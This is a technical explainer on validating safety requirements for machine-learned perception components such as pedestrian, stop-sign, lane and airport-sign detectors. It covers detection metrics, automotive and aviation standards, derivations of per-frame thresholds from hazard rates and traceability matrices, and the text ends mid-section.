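# Validating safety requirements for machine-learned perception: matching tests to requirements, and what passing them proves

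## What a learned perception component is and why it is hard to validate

A learned perception component is the part of a system that uses a trained model to recognise objects or conditions in sensor data. In a car, it turns data from cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into statements such as "pedestrian ahead", and other software brakes or steers based on them. Aircraft and trains can use such components too, for example to read airport signs or find obstacles on the track. The term includes any filter or monitor attached to the model, because the brakes respond to their combined output.

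A learned perception component can contribute to an accident by missing a person or by reporting one who is not there. Before release, its developers have to argue that such errors will be rare enough. To do so, they state safety requirements, test the component against them and interpret the results. Engineers have long done the same for ordinary software, but much of what they rely on in that work is unavailable for a learned component because of how developers build it.

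### One pedestrian detector

A detector connected to a camera behind a car's windscreen, for example, takes one image, called a frame, as its input. A high-definition colour frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with three colour values each, or about 6.2 million numbers, though a preprocessing step usually shrinks or crops it first. The detector outputs a list of detections. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) explains that each detection has three parts: a class ("pedestrian"), a bounding box (a rectangle around the object) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detections with a confidence score of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten. Other software then combines the lists from successive frames, often with data from other sensors, and decides whether to brake.

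The rule that turns the 6.2 million numbers into the list is learned from examples, not written by a programmer. Developers collect images, and people mark the correct boxes and classes on them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual mathematical description. The training set consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each made up of an image x and its label y. An unknown function f links the images to the labels, and training searches for a function h that approximates f. In a modern detector, h is a deep neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how far the output of h is from the labels, and an algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce that distance.

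Developers want h to generalise, i.e. to work on images outside the training set as well. The loss on the training images does not measure this. It can be low whether h responds to people or to something that happened to accompany them in those images. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, repeats an example from the automotive standard ISO 21448 in which detection algorithms ignore a skateboard because it moves faster than the pedestrians in the training data. This behaviour came from training on data that contained only slow pedestrians, not from a rule that someone wrote.

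### Why code-based assurance does not carry over

Conventional software assurance starts from a written specification. Engineers break it down until they can trace each piece of code to a requirement, and testers check each requirement. They also measure code coverage, the share of the program that the tests execute. The strictest safety standards require a form of coverage in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Coverage is useful because if no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, then a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

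Nobody can write a detailed specification for a pedestrian detector, because it would have to define every arrangement of pixels that shows a pedestrian, including one who is crouching, carrying an umbrella or standing half behind a parked van. Paterson and colleagues describe representative data sets as taking the place of detailed specifications, but a data set is a weak substitute because it gives the right answer only for the images in it. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, conclude from earlier literature that perception cannot be fully verified because it cannot be fully specified, and that perception testing is therefore incomplete in general.

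Code coverage fails for a different reason. The program that runs a network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, and practically every image passes through all of it. A good detector differs from a useless one in its weights, which code coverage does not measure because they are data. In *DeepXplore* (2017), an early work on testing neural networks, ten randomly picked inputs executed 100% of the code of every network compared, while neuron coverage, the share of neurons that the inputs activated, never rose above 34%.

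*DeepXplore* proposed measuring test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code, and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) followed with a broader family of criteria meant to capture causal relations inside the network. Neuron coverage has not held up well as a measure of safety. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between such coverage and a network's performance, or its robustness to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors. The paper also argues that even better coverage metrics would not reveal gaps shared by the training and test images. High neuron coverage means that the tests exercised many of the features the model learned in training, so coverage can be high even if neither set of images includes, for example, wheelchair users.

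Aviation engineers have the same problem. In its list of assurance challenges for machine learning, the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace (2023) noted that full coverage is too easy to reach and cannot reveal missing requirements or insufficient data. Tracing code to requirements is also pointless, because no weight or line of the program represents a design choice made to satisfy a particular requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing aerospace standards for compatibility with machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

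The established methods don't apply to learned behaviour, but they do apply to the ordinary code that loads the frame and carries out the arithmetic, and to memory errors that can corrupt a weight. Paterson and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they call these methods "not applicable" to machine-learned components. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates battery charge, therefore begins by separating the parts that conventional functional safety still covers from those that need something else.

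### Failure without a fault

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing a test track in the dark. When the dummy wore black under 20 lux of street lighting, the Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84% on average. The researchers then added reflective strips to the limbs and joints of the black clothing, in a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. With the strips, neither the Mazda nor the Honda CR-V slowed at all under any lighting. The third car, a Subaru Forester, avoided the dummy in every trial but one.

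The cause is not known. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline, but they recorded the cars' motion and dashboards, not the detectors' output, so the weakness could also be in the software that decides when to brake. They report no broken part, and the same two cars did brake for the dummy in other clothes. The American motoring organisation AAA found a similar inconsistency in four newer cars (*Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation*, 2025). High-visibility clothing did no harm by day, when the cars avoided 95% of collisions. At night its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car. Seven cars are too few to show how common the problem is, but they show that a system can pass one test and fail a slightly different one even when nothing is broken.

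The automotive standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without such a fault, because a system's specification or performance is insufficient. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), adapts and extends both standards for AI. AMLAS, a method that Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York, guides developers in building a safety case for a machine-learned component, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the component is acceptably safe.

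A detector that ignores reflective strips may not violate any written specification, so a standard about faults may not cover the failure. ISO (2022) acknowledges in its introduction to ISO 21448 that such insufficiencies can be read as systematic faults, but it treats them separately because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. Pavlitska et al. (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, compared the standards with a list of known weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and judged that ISO 26262 covers none of them.

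### The terms of a safety claim

A claim about a detector's safety holds only within its operational design domain, which describes the roads, weather, speeds and kinds of object the system is meant to handle. A safety requirement states what the component must do within that domain, and how reliably, to keep a named hazard acceptably rare. In an example from Paterson and colleagues, a stop-sign detector must detect any stop sign on the vehicle's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

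To check such a requirement, testers need ground truth, a record of what was in front of the sensor. People can produce it by drawing boxes on images, or a second, more accurate set of sensors can observe the same scene. Both methods make errors. If an annotator misses a pedestrian, testers will count no error when the detector also misses that pedestrian, and a false alarm when it detects them.

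Verification checks whether the component meets its stated requirements. Validation checks whether those requirements, and the component that meets them, give safe behaviour in real use. The stop-sign detector could pass verification but fail validation. Suppose it meets its requirement by reaching 95%, but the missing 5% of frames all belong to a few signs behind branches. The car would then drive past those signs every time. Here, "validation activity" means any work that supplies evidence for either check, whether a test, an analysis or an expert review.

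The acceptance criterion states what level of risk is acceptable. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), the draft of ISO 21448, gives the example of one accident per a given number of kilometres, taken from traffic statistics. The validation target is the measurable value that developers use to argue that they have met the criterion. *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* describes it as the hours of operation or the mileage needed for that purpose (SOTIF means "safety of the intended functionality"). The two numbers are easy to confuse. If the criterion is one accident per million kilometres, a million kilometres without an accident is not yet good evidence that a car meets it, because a car with a worse accident rate can also drive that far without an accident by luck.

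### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Scoring a detector starts with a decision about when a reported box matches a true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. The measure falls quickly in between. A box of exactly the right size that sits a quarter of its width too far to one side scores 0.6, and at half its width it scores only 0.33. Testers set a threshold, most often 0.5 or 0.75. A detection that matches a real object of the same class above the threshold is a hit (a "true positive" in the literature). A detection without such a match is a false alarm (a "false positive"), and a real object without a matching detection is a miss (a "false negative"). Two ratios summarise the counts:

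recall = hits / (hits + misses)

precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct. Padilla and colleagues give an example in which a detector reported 12 boxes on 12 images containing 12 cats. The arithmetic is the same for pedestrians. The first two rows below use the paper's counts, and the third follows from the overlaps it lists.

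| Lowest confidence accepted | IoU must exceed | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.50 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.76 | 0.50 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.76 | 0.75 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The detector and the images are the same in all three rows. Accepting less confident detections raises recall from 0.67 to 0.92 but adds one false alarm. Requiring tighter boxes then turns three hits, with overlaps between 0.70 and 0.74, into three misses and three false alarms. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the confidence and overlap thresholds. Neither ratio is enough alone, because a detector could find every pedestrian by covering the image with boxes of every size, or avoid all false alarms by reporting nothing. False alarms matter on the road as well as misses, since a car that brakes for nothing risks being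 hit from behind.

The table lacks a fourth count, true negatives, which are the cases a test correctly clears. In medical screening each patient is one case, so a clinic can count the healthy people whom the test cleared. An object detector could report a box of any size at any position in an image, so there is no limit to the number of boxes it correctly left out. Accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct) and the textbook false positive rate (false alarms divided by false alarms plus true negatives) both need a count of true negatives. A tester who made up a large enough number could make almost any detector look nearly perfect.

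According to Hoss and colleagues, UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, calls for at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate to support manufacturers' claims about perception. A detector's false positive rate has to be given per frame, per hour or per kilometre. Paterson and colleagues use frames, and require the probability of a false stop sign on the planned route to stay below 1% in each frame. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, 1% comes to roughly one false report every three seconds, which the later software would have to filter out.

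### Three questions for a validation record

A reader of any validation record can ask whether the requirement is right, whether the evidence addresses it, and whether there is enough evidence. The night-time braking tests illustrate all three questions. The Honda that did not slow for reflective strips had earlier earned an "advanced" night-time rating, according to *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where Kidd and Spivey did their work. The dummies in the institute's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers. If a manufacturer's requirement covers only pedestrians dressed like that, the requirement is wrong, however well the car meets it. If the requirement covers all pedestrians but the evidence comes from dummies in one outfit, the evidence addresses only part of the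 requirement. Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials in each condition, which is plenty to expose a car that never slows down. The Subaru avoided the dummy in 52 of 53 trials, but 53 trials are far too few to show that its failures with real pedestrians would be rare enough.

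## Deriving requirements that a test can check

Whether the Subaru's 52 successes in 53 trials are acceptable depends on how often a car can be allowed to fail to brake for a pedestrian. Developers have to derive that limit from the harm they want to prevent, then convert it into a number they can measure on the detector. Published derivations for stop signs, lane markings and airport signs show how this works and where the reasoning tends to fail.

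### From a hazard to a threshold

A derivation starts with a hazard, such as a car driving past a stop sign without stopping. Safety engineers set a tolerable rate for it, usually per hour or per distance driven. Since the car can only miss a sign where there is one, the rate has two factors. ISO 21448 uses a formula of this kind in an annex, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. In words:

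rate of the hazard = rate of encounters × probability of failure in one encounter

Suppose engineers tolerate one missed stop sign per million miles. On country roads with one stop sign per mile, the car can miss at most one sign in a million. In a town with ten stop signs per mile, it can miss at most one in ten million. A developer who extends the operational design domain from country roads to towns therefore has to recalculate the allowed miss rate per sign, even if the detector stays the same.

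The last step is to turn the permitted failures per encounter into a threshold the model must meet. This is usually the weakest step in the derivation, because testers score a detector frame by frame, while the car needs one correct decision per sign.

### Stop signs

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through a stop-sign detector for the British standards body BSI. The starting point is a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no value. Three safety requirements follow:

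- The component must detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres, as Paterson and colleagues also require.
- Where there is no stop sign on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The 80 metres should give the car room to stop comfortably from its top speed, with the worst brakes and road surface it may have. Hawkins does not state that speed. Braking at 3 m/s², a car can stop within 80 metres from about 79 km/h if it reacts instantly. The position error is limited because a sign may apply only to other traffic, such as vehicles leaving a motorway, and a car that misplaces the sign may brake abruptly. No calculation connects the 95% to the permissible number of misses, or the 1.2 metres to a road layout.

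The wording on false detections has two readings. It can mean that the component must avoid false detections with a probability above 99%, which limits them to 1% of frames. It can also mean that only a false detection rate above 99% is forbidden, so a component that reported a nonexistent sign in 98 frames out of 100 would pass. The parallel example by Paterson and colleagues sets a limit of 1%, which shows that Hawkins must intend the first reading, but a tester who has only the sentence can't be sure.

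Hawkins then replaces all three requirements with a single one for the model, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises a detector's precision over all levels of recall in one number between 0 and 1, and mAP averages it over the classes of object. Because mAP combines several kinds of error, good performance on one can hide poor performance on another. A detector that finds 90% of the signs, always misses the rest and raises no false alarms has an average precision of 0.90. This detector meets the model requirement but misses twice as many frames as the first safety requirement allows.

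Hawkins recognises that someone has to justify the 0.90, and proposes to show that a box with too little overlap to count towards the mAP also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But safety depends on the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres off also fails the overlap test, and this is often false. If a box is centred on a sign 80 metres away but has only half its area, the overlap is 0.5, which many tests accept. A system that judged distance by apparent size would then place the sign 113 metres away.

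Another requirement is that mAP stay the same across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, sign obstruction and sign damage. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show why a requirement should name its conditions. They tuned a lidar car detector to keep the share of wrong detections below a limit in one condition, then used the same setting in another. When results were counted by frames, the detector exceeded some of the limits at long range and in rain. Transferred settings that stayed within the limit did so by rejecting most of the correct detections too.

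### From frames to encounters

Suppose a car covers the last 80 metres to a stop sign at 72 km/h and its detector processes ten frames a second, so the sign appears in 40 frames. Overall, the detector misses stop signs in 5% of the frames that contain them, the most the first safety requirement allows. How often does it miss a sign in all 40 frames?

If the misses are independent from frame to frame, the detector misses a sign in all 40 frames with probability 0.05⁴⁰, or about once in 10⁵² signs. If they are fully dependent, so that the detector sees a given sign either in every frame or in none, it misses one sign in 20. Both detectors score 95% when tested on individual frames. Against the hypothetical tolerance of one missed sign in a million, the first detector's miss rate is 10⁴⁶ times lower than required, and the second's is 50,000 times too high.

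Real detectors lie somewhere in between, but successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a detector that fails in one frame will often fail in the next for the same reason. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a real-world test in which a person partly hid a stop sign from a car approaching at 25 mph. The paper calls the result a systemic failure, with a consensus that no sign was there. One scene doesn't show how common such failures are, though the same pattern appeared in some of the paper's simulations.

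The software that uses the detector's output is also affected more by consecutive misses than by the average miss rate. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stationary one. The tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, drops an object after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If the same 14 misses were scattered over a longer approach, the tracker would not drop the stationary car.

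A requirement can directly limit runs of consecutive misses. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) require that a detector miss a pedestrian in no more than one frame in five, because the next component ignores changes that last a single frame. The paper does not specify whether this limit applies to every five consecutive frames or to the average over the approach. Under the first reading, two misses in a row violate the requirement. Under the second, a detector could miss a pedestrian for one continuous second of a five-second approach, and a car at 60 km/h travels almost 17 metres in that second.

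Counting whole encounters avoids the conversion but leaves far fewer cases. When Patel and Jung counted recorded sequences instead of frames, neither of the two public datasets they used was large enough to show whether any of their limits was met. The question of how to correct a sample size for related frames comes up again in the section on the number of tests.

### Lane markings

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for a machine-learned model from a numerical safety target. The system studied keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway at 31 m/s (112 km/h). The top-level requirement is that the car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For the perception function, this means that the error in the car's estimated sideways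 position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

To derive a requirement for the model, they require the probability of failing in all 143 frames to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They then assume that a failure makes further failures more likely, by a factor of 1.05 per frame, and calculate that the model may fail in at most 2.7% of frames, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973. However, their final requirement is an accuracy of 0.889.

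They do not print the equation behind 0.973, but this one reproduces it, with p as the probability of failure in the first frame:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰

Its solution is p = 0.027. The trouble is that the factors on the left are supposed to be probabilities, and from the 76th frame on they are greater than 1. The last is about 27. Capping them at 1 changes the answer a great deal, as does any other assumption about how the frames are related:

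| Assumption about the 143 frames | Highest failure rate per frame | Accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Frames are independent | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Failure grows 5% more likely per frame, capped at 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Failure grows 5% more likely per frame, without a cap | 0.027 | 0.973 |
| A failure, once begun, always lasts | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.9999999994 |

The safety target is the same in every row, but the required accuracy ranges from worse than guessing to a level that no test could confirm. Shahbeigi and colleagues' requirement falls between these extremes because they use a figure of 5%, for which they cite no measurement.

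Lowering the requirement from 0.973 to 0.889 lets the model fail in four times as many frames. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the calculated value against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". Mitigations could be a good reason. For example, the lane tracker can extrapolate from earlier detections for up to 0.94 seconds, which should make short gaps harmless. But the calculation should then include the tracker, and no such calculation appears. Validation results are a worse reason, because a requirement lowered towards what the model already achieves can no longer show that the model is inadequate. As published, 0.889 is a judgement, and only 0.973 can be traced back to 10⁻⁸.

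Other numbers in the derivation are also inconsistent. For frames in which the model reports no marking, the paper allows a run of fewer than 94 and derives a limit of 0.798 per frame. This apparently assumes that frames are independent (0.798⁹⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁰), although the paper treats them as related when it derives another limit. It also derives the requirements for recall (above 0.910) and precision (above 0.995) from the 2.7% that the accuracy requirement has just relaxed. If every frame contains a marking, a recall of 0.910 lets the model fail in 9% of frames.

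The units are also a problem. If 94 frames correspond to the 0.94 seconds of extrapolation, the camera delivers 100 frames a second, and an hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of 143 frames. A probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each run could add up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 150 times the top-level limit. The position requirement specifies a mean squared error "less than 0.66 m", but squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of 0.81 m.

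Shahbeigi and colleagues left their full derivations to a later paper, which may resolve some of this. They also say that the probabilities cannot cover a failure that recurs whenever the same input appears. Such a failure is certain given that input, so developers have to find and remove it. If validation finds such a failure, they want the earlier assumptions withdrawn and the safety process repeated.

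### Airport signs

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system can also brake, but Pai analyses only the warning. In civil aviation, the tolerable probability of a failure depends on its severity. A missing warning counts as minor because pilots also look out for the signs, so its limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai uses a fault tree, which traces how component failures combine into a system failure, to allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

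The component has 12 images in which to recognise a sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of three seconds and another 20 metres while braking. If the camera can make out the sign from 85 metres, 19 metres remain, or about 1.2 seconds. The component confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, and therefore fails when the network misses it in 7 or more. For independent images with a miss probability p, the binomial formula gives

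P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) pᵐ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed from m = 7 to 12

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. The result just reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires p to be at most 0.1, for which the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. The requirement for the network is then a recall of at least 0.9 on test data. Unlike the lane-marking case, every step from the safety objective to the network is there to check.

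The permitted miss rate also depends on how many confirming images the component needs. With 5, the network may miss up to 17.7% of images, and with 7, up to 8.7%. Requiring fewer makes the network's task easier, but it also makes it easier for a few false detections to add up to a false warning. Pai's model leaves out false detections, which Pai concedes makes the requirements too optimistic.

The formula also assumes that images are independent, and Pai says they are not. If the 10% of missed images all belong to the same tenth of the signs, the component misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit. Much weaker dependence can still put it over the limit. Suppose the network never detects one sign in a hundred, perhaps because the paint has faded, and misses the other signs in 9.1% of images. It still misses 10% of images overall, but it misses at least 1% of signs completely, 50 times the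 limit.

Pai gives two arguments for the assumption. The first is that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, a network that is always wrong, so requirements based on them are the "tolerable worst-case". This argument fails because the network with the faded signs is worse than the random model and still meets the recall requirement. The second argument is better. Pai uses independence only to set the requirements, and demands that testers verify all of them on realistic, related images, including the original limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for whole signs. Testing against that limit would expose the problem with the faded signs. A team could still go wrong by testing only the recall of 0.9, which takes much less work, and treating the other requirements as proven.

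### Human performance as the yardstick

A requirement can be derived from what people can see instead of from an accident rate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, require that if a change to an image does not affect human recognition, it should not affect the model's either. They measure the change on a scale called Δv, which runs from 0 (invisible or harmless) to 1. The scale is based on an existing measure of how much visual information an altered image preserves.

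To find how much an image can change before people start to misjudge it, researchers altered images in eight ways, including blur, frost and brightness. They showed the images to about 2,000 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car in them. For frost, human accuracy did not drop until the visual change, Δv, exceeded 0.84. A model's accuracy on images frosted up to that level must therefore be no lower than on the originals. A second kind of requirement is only that the model give the same answer before and after the change, which testers can check without labelled images.

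None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. For some models, this failure is only weak evidence of a problem. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 99.53% on original images and 99.08% on images with added noise. To pass, a model had to show, by more than the scatter in the measurements, that it had not become worse. With the scatter Hu and colleagues report, ResNet-50 would have needed about 100.5% on the noisy images. Models trained on a set of small, low-resolution images showed clearer weaknesses, and one lost 8 percentage points when the contrast changed. A follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), tested 14 kinds of image corruption and found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier benchmarks had suggested.

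Such requirements justify the range of conditions to test, but they do not set a level of safety, because they compare a model only with itself. In one of the paper's examples, a model gets a third of the images right both before and after the change and satisfies the requirement. The 200-millisecond viewing time also makes the standard lenient, since a driver can usually look for longer. The experiments covered classifying whole images, whereas a pedestrian detector also has to find the person in a scene.

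Railway researchers want to use human performance more directly, as the level that a driverless train has to match. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) discusses several ways to measure it, including error rate, reaction time and distance from an obstacle when the driver notices it. The choice of measure affects what a test can show, because a detector may notice obstacles from further away than a driver on average and still miss more of them. Hawkins has a similar difficulty with fog, where the stop-sign detector is supposed to be at least as capable as a competent human driver. The detector keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, but there is no figure for drivers in the same haze.

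### Checking the requirements themselves

One way to validate requirements is to have experts review them. Reviewers can catch ambiguous sentences, mismatched units and faulty arithmetic without running anything. For instance, Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 metres because a car at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h per second needs "around 50 metres" to stop. It needs only 25 metres; 50 metres is how far it would travel without slowing down in the three seconds it takes to stop. This mistake is on the safe side, and leaves a second and a half to react, but the same mistake in another calculation might not be.

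Reviewers are less able to judge whether a number is strict enough. An experienced engineer can see that detecting a stop sign in 95% of frames is a plausible requirement, but not how often a car with such a detector would drive past a stop sign without stopping. Reviewers from the same field may also overlook the same hazards as the people who wrote the requirements.

Simulation can test whether the permitted error rates are strict enough. Engineers replace the detector with a program that knows where every sign is and makes exactly as many errors as the requirements permit. For Hawkins's detector, it would miss signs in 5% of frames, report nonexistent signs in 1% and shift the rest by 1.2 metres. If the simulated car then fails too often, the requirements are too weak, however good the real detector may be. The engineers still have to decide how to distribute the errors. If they scatter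 the 5% at random, the car will stop at practically every sign, but if they concentrate it on particular signs, the car will fail to stop at one in 20. A car could therefore pass a simulation with scattered errors even though the requirement also permits the more dangerous concentrated errors.

Engineers can also run a real detector in the simulation to see which requirements its failures call into question. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues did this in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) with a braking system that was required to always detect pedestrians. They varied the pedestrians' size, clothing, distance and direction, as well as the weather. The system consistently failed to brake for children and had trouble in moderate fog. The requirement had rested on an unstated assumption that pedestrians would be visible, so Bennaceur and colleagues added explicit limits on visibility, response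 time and detection confidence.

The method used by Bennaceur and colleagues can only find gaps along the dimensions that someone thought to vary, and they do not claim that it finds every failure. The reported experiments included nobody running and nobody pushing a wheelchair. The method also lets a team respond to a failure by changing the requirement instead of the system. Changing the requirement to exclude thick fog, for example, is legitimate if the car then stays out of thick fog. Otherwise, the change only makes the test easier to pass.

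### Requirements in industry

The published derivations are all research or teaching examples, and companies rarely publish their own. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on perception for vehicles, mostly in the Swedish car industry. Interviewees commonly complained that requirements fall behind the systems they describe. Teams retrain a model or fit a new sensor but leave the old accuracy thresholds and uncertainty margins in the documents. Tests based on those documents then check the new system against requirements written for the old one. Teams can also add new abilities, such as predicting where a pedestrian will walk, before anyone has written down how accurate they must be.

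Some of the interviewees' working rules are also hard to reconcile with deriving requirements from hazards. A machine-learning engineer said the main requirement is that if a new version gets worse at something, a more important improvement elsewhere must justify it. This is a sensible way to choose between two models, but it sets no minimum performance, so after several releases a detector could be much worse at recognising children than an earlier, approved version. Another interviewee's company estimates accuracy in every scenario and uses the lowest figure, which is closer to what a safety requirement needs. An engineering manager reported that countries have begun to adapt the tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, so one detector may have to meet several versions of the same requirement.

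Sixteen interviews cannot show how widespread these practices are. Saeeda and Abraham also relied on interviewees' accounts and did not compare actual requirements with the systems in use. They recommend that companies keep a register of outstanding re-validations and update requirements together with data and models. For a derived threshold, this means repeating the derivation whenever an input changes, such as the frame rate, the tracker's rules or the number of signs per mile.

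## Assigning validation activities to each requirement

Once a requirement has a number, someone has to decide what would show that the component meets it. Even a large, careful test can be irrelevant to the requirement. For example, a high score on thousands of clear daytime images is no evidence that the component works in fog. Engineers therefore record which activities supply evidence for each requirement, so others can check that the activities fit the requirement.

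### What each activity can establish

The table lists the main kinds of activity, using the stop-sign detector as the example. Verification data are test data that the people who build or tune the model have no access to. In a closed-loop test, the component's output affects what the vehicle does, which changes the component's next input.

| Activity | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
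|---|---|---|
| Data-set check | The images include the listed kinds of rain, fog and glare, and their labels are correct | How well the detector performs on them |
| Model test on verification data | How often the detector misses signs in images that are new to it | How it performs in conditions missing from the images, or whether the car stops |
| Test with altered images | How much added haze or blur the detector tolerates | Whether real fog has the same effect |
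| Formal proof | No input in a precisely defined set leads to a forbidden output | Anything about inputs outside the set |
| Simulation | How the car behaves in situations too rare or dangerous to stage | Whether a real camera on a real road would give the same result |
| Closed-loop track or road test | The real car stops, with its own camera, computer and brakes | How often it fails in rare situations |
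| Expert review | A requirement, data set or argument contains a mistake or a gap | How often the detector fails |

Checking the data set can reveal problems that testing the model would miss. In Hawkins's example, the images come from German roads, but the car is meant for the United Kingdom. Checks of the data set find road signs that British roads do not have and too few images with heavy rain. A detector trained and tested on those images could score well despite both problems.

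The level of alteration in test images needs to be matched to real-world conditions. Testers add artificial haze to images until the stop-sign detector's mAP is too low, which gives a haze limit of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues, who call their version of this result illustrative, argue that the detector is robust enough if the fog it will encounter stays below that level. But they do not convert 0.5 into a visibility in metres, so a tester could not compare it with the fog on a particular road.

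A track test covers everything from the camera to the brakes, so it is hard to tell what the detector contributed. A car may stop because its map lists the junction, even though the detector missed the sign. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, also suggest a shadow deployment, in which the new component runs in real traffic while another, stable system is in use. This provides realistic inputs at little risk. However, the new component's mistakes don't affect the vehicle, so the test cannot show whether the car would recover from them.

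### A traceability matrix for the stop-sign detector

A traceability matrix is a table that links each requirement to the data and activities that supply evidence for it. This draft for the three stop-sign requirements has invented results and four deliberate defects:

| Activity and result | Detection in 95% of frames | False signs in under 1% of frames | Position within 1.2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
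| Model test on verification data: mAP of 0.92 | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Neuron coverage on the same images: 80% | | | |

The column for false signs is empty, so this requirement has no evidence. Testers may not be able to get that evidence from the images they have. If every image contains a stop sign, they cannot measure how often the detector reports one on a road that has none.

The row for neuron coverage is empty too, because no requirement mentions it. A test that serves no requirement does no direct harm, but it makes the file look more thorough than it is. Sometimes such a test points to a missing requirement. If testers had added a test with vandalised signs because those signs worried them, the right response would be to write a requirement for them.

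mAP has ticks in two columns but measures neither the share of frames in which the detector finds the sign nor the position error in metres.

Finally, the two ticks come from one result, so counting them separately overstates the evidence, and a labelling mistake in the test images could invalidate both. Evidence can also be overcounted within a single column. If testers photograph 200 signs and then add haze to the photographs, both results come from the same 200 signs.

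Empty rows and columns are easy to find, and a computer can check for them. The other two defects are harder to notice because the cells look complete. Hawkins's published example contains both. It uses a single mAP threshold for all three safety requirements, although Hawkins warns that anyone who defines such a metric must understand how it combines the requirements.

A better matrix names the quantity to measure for each requirement:

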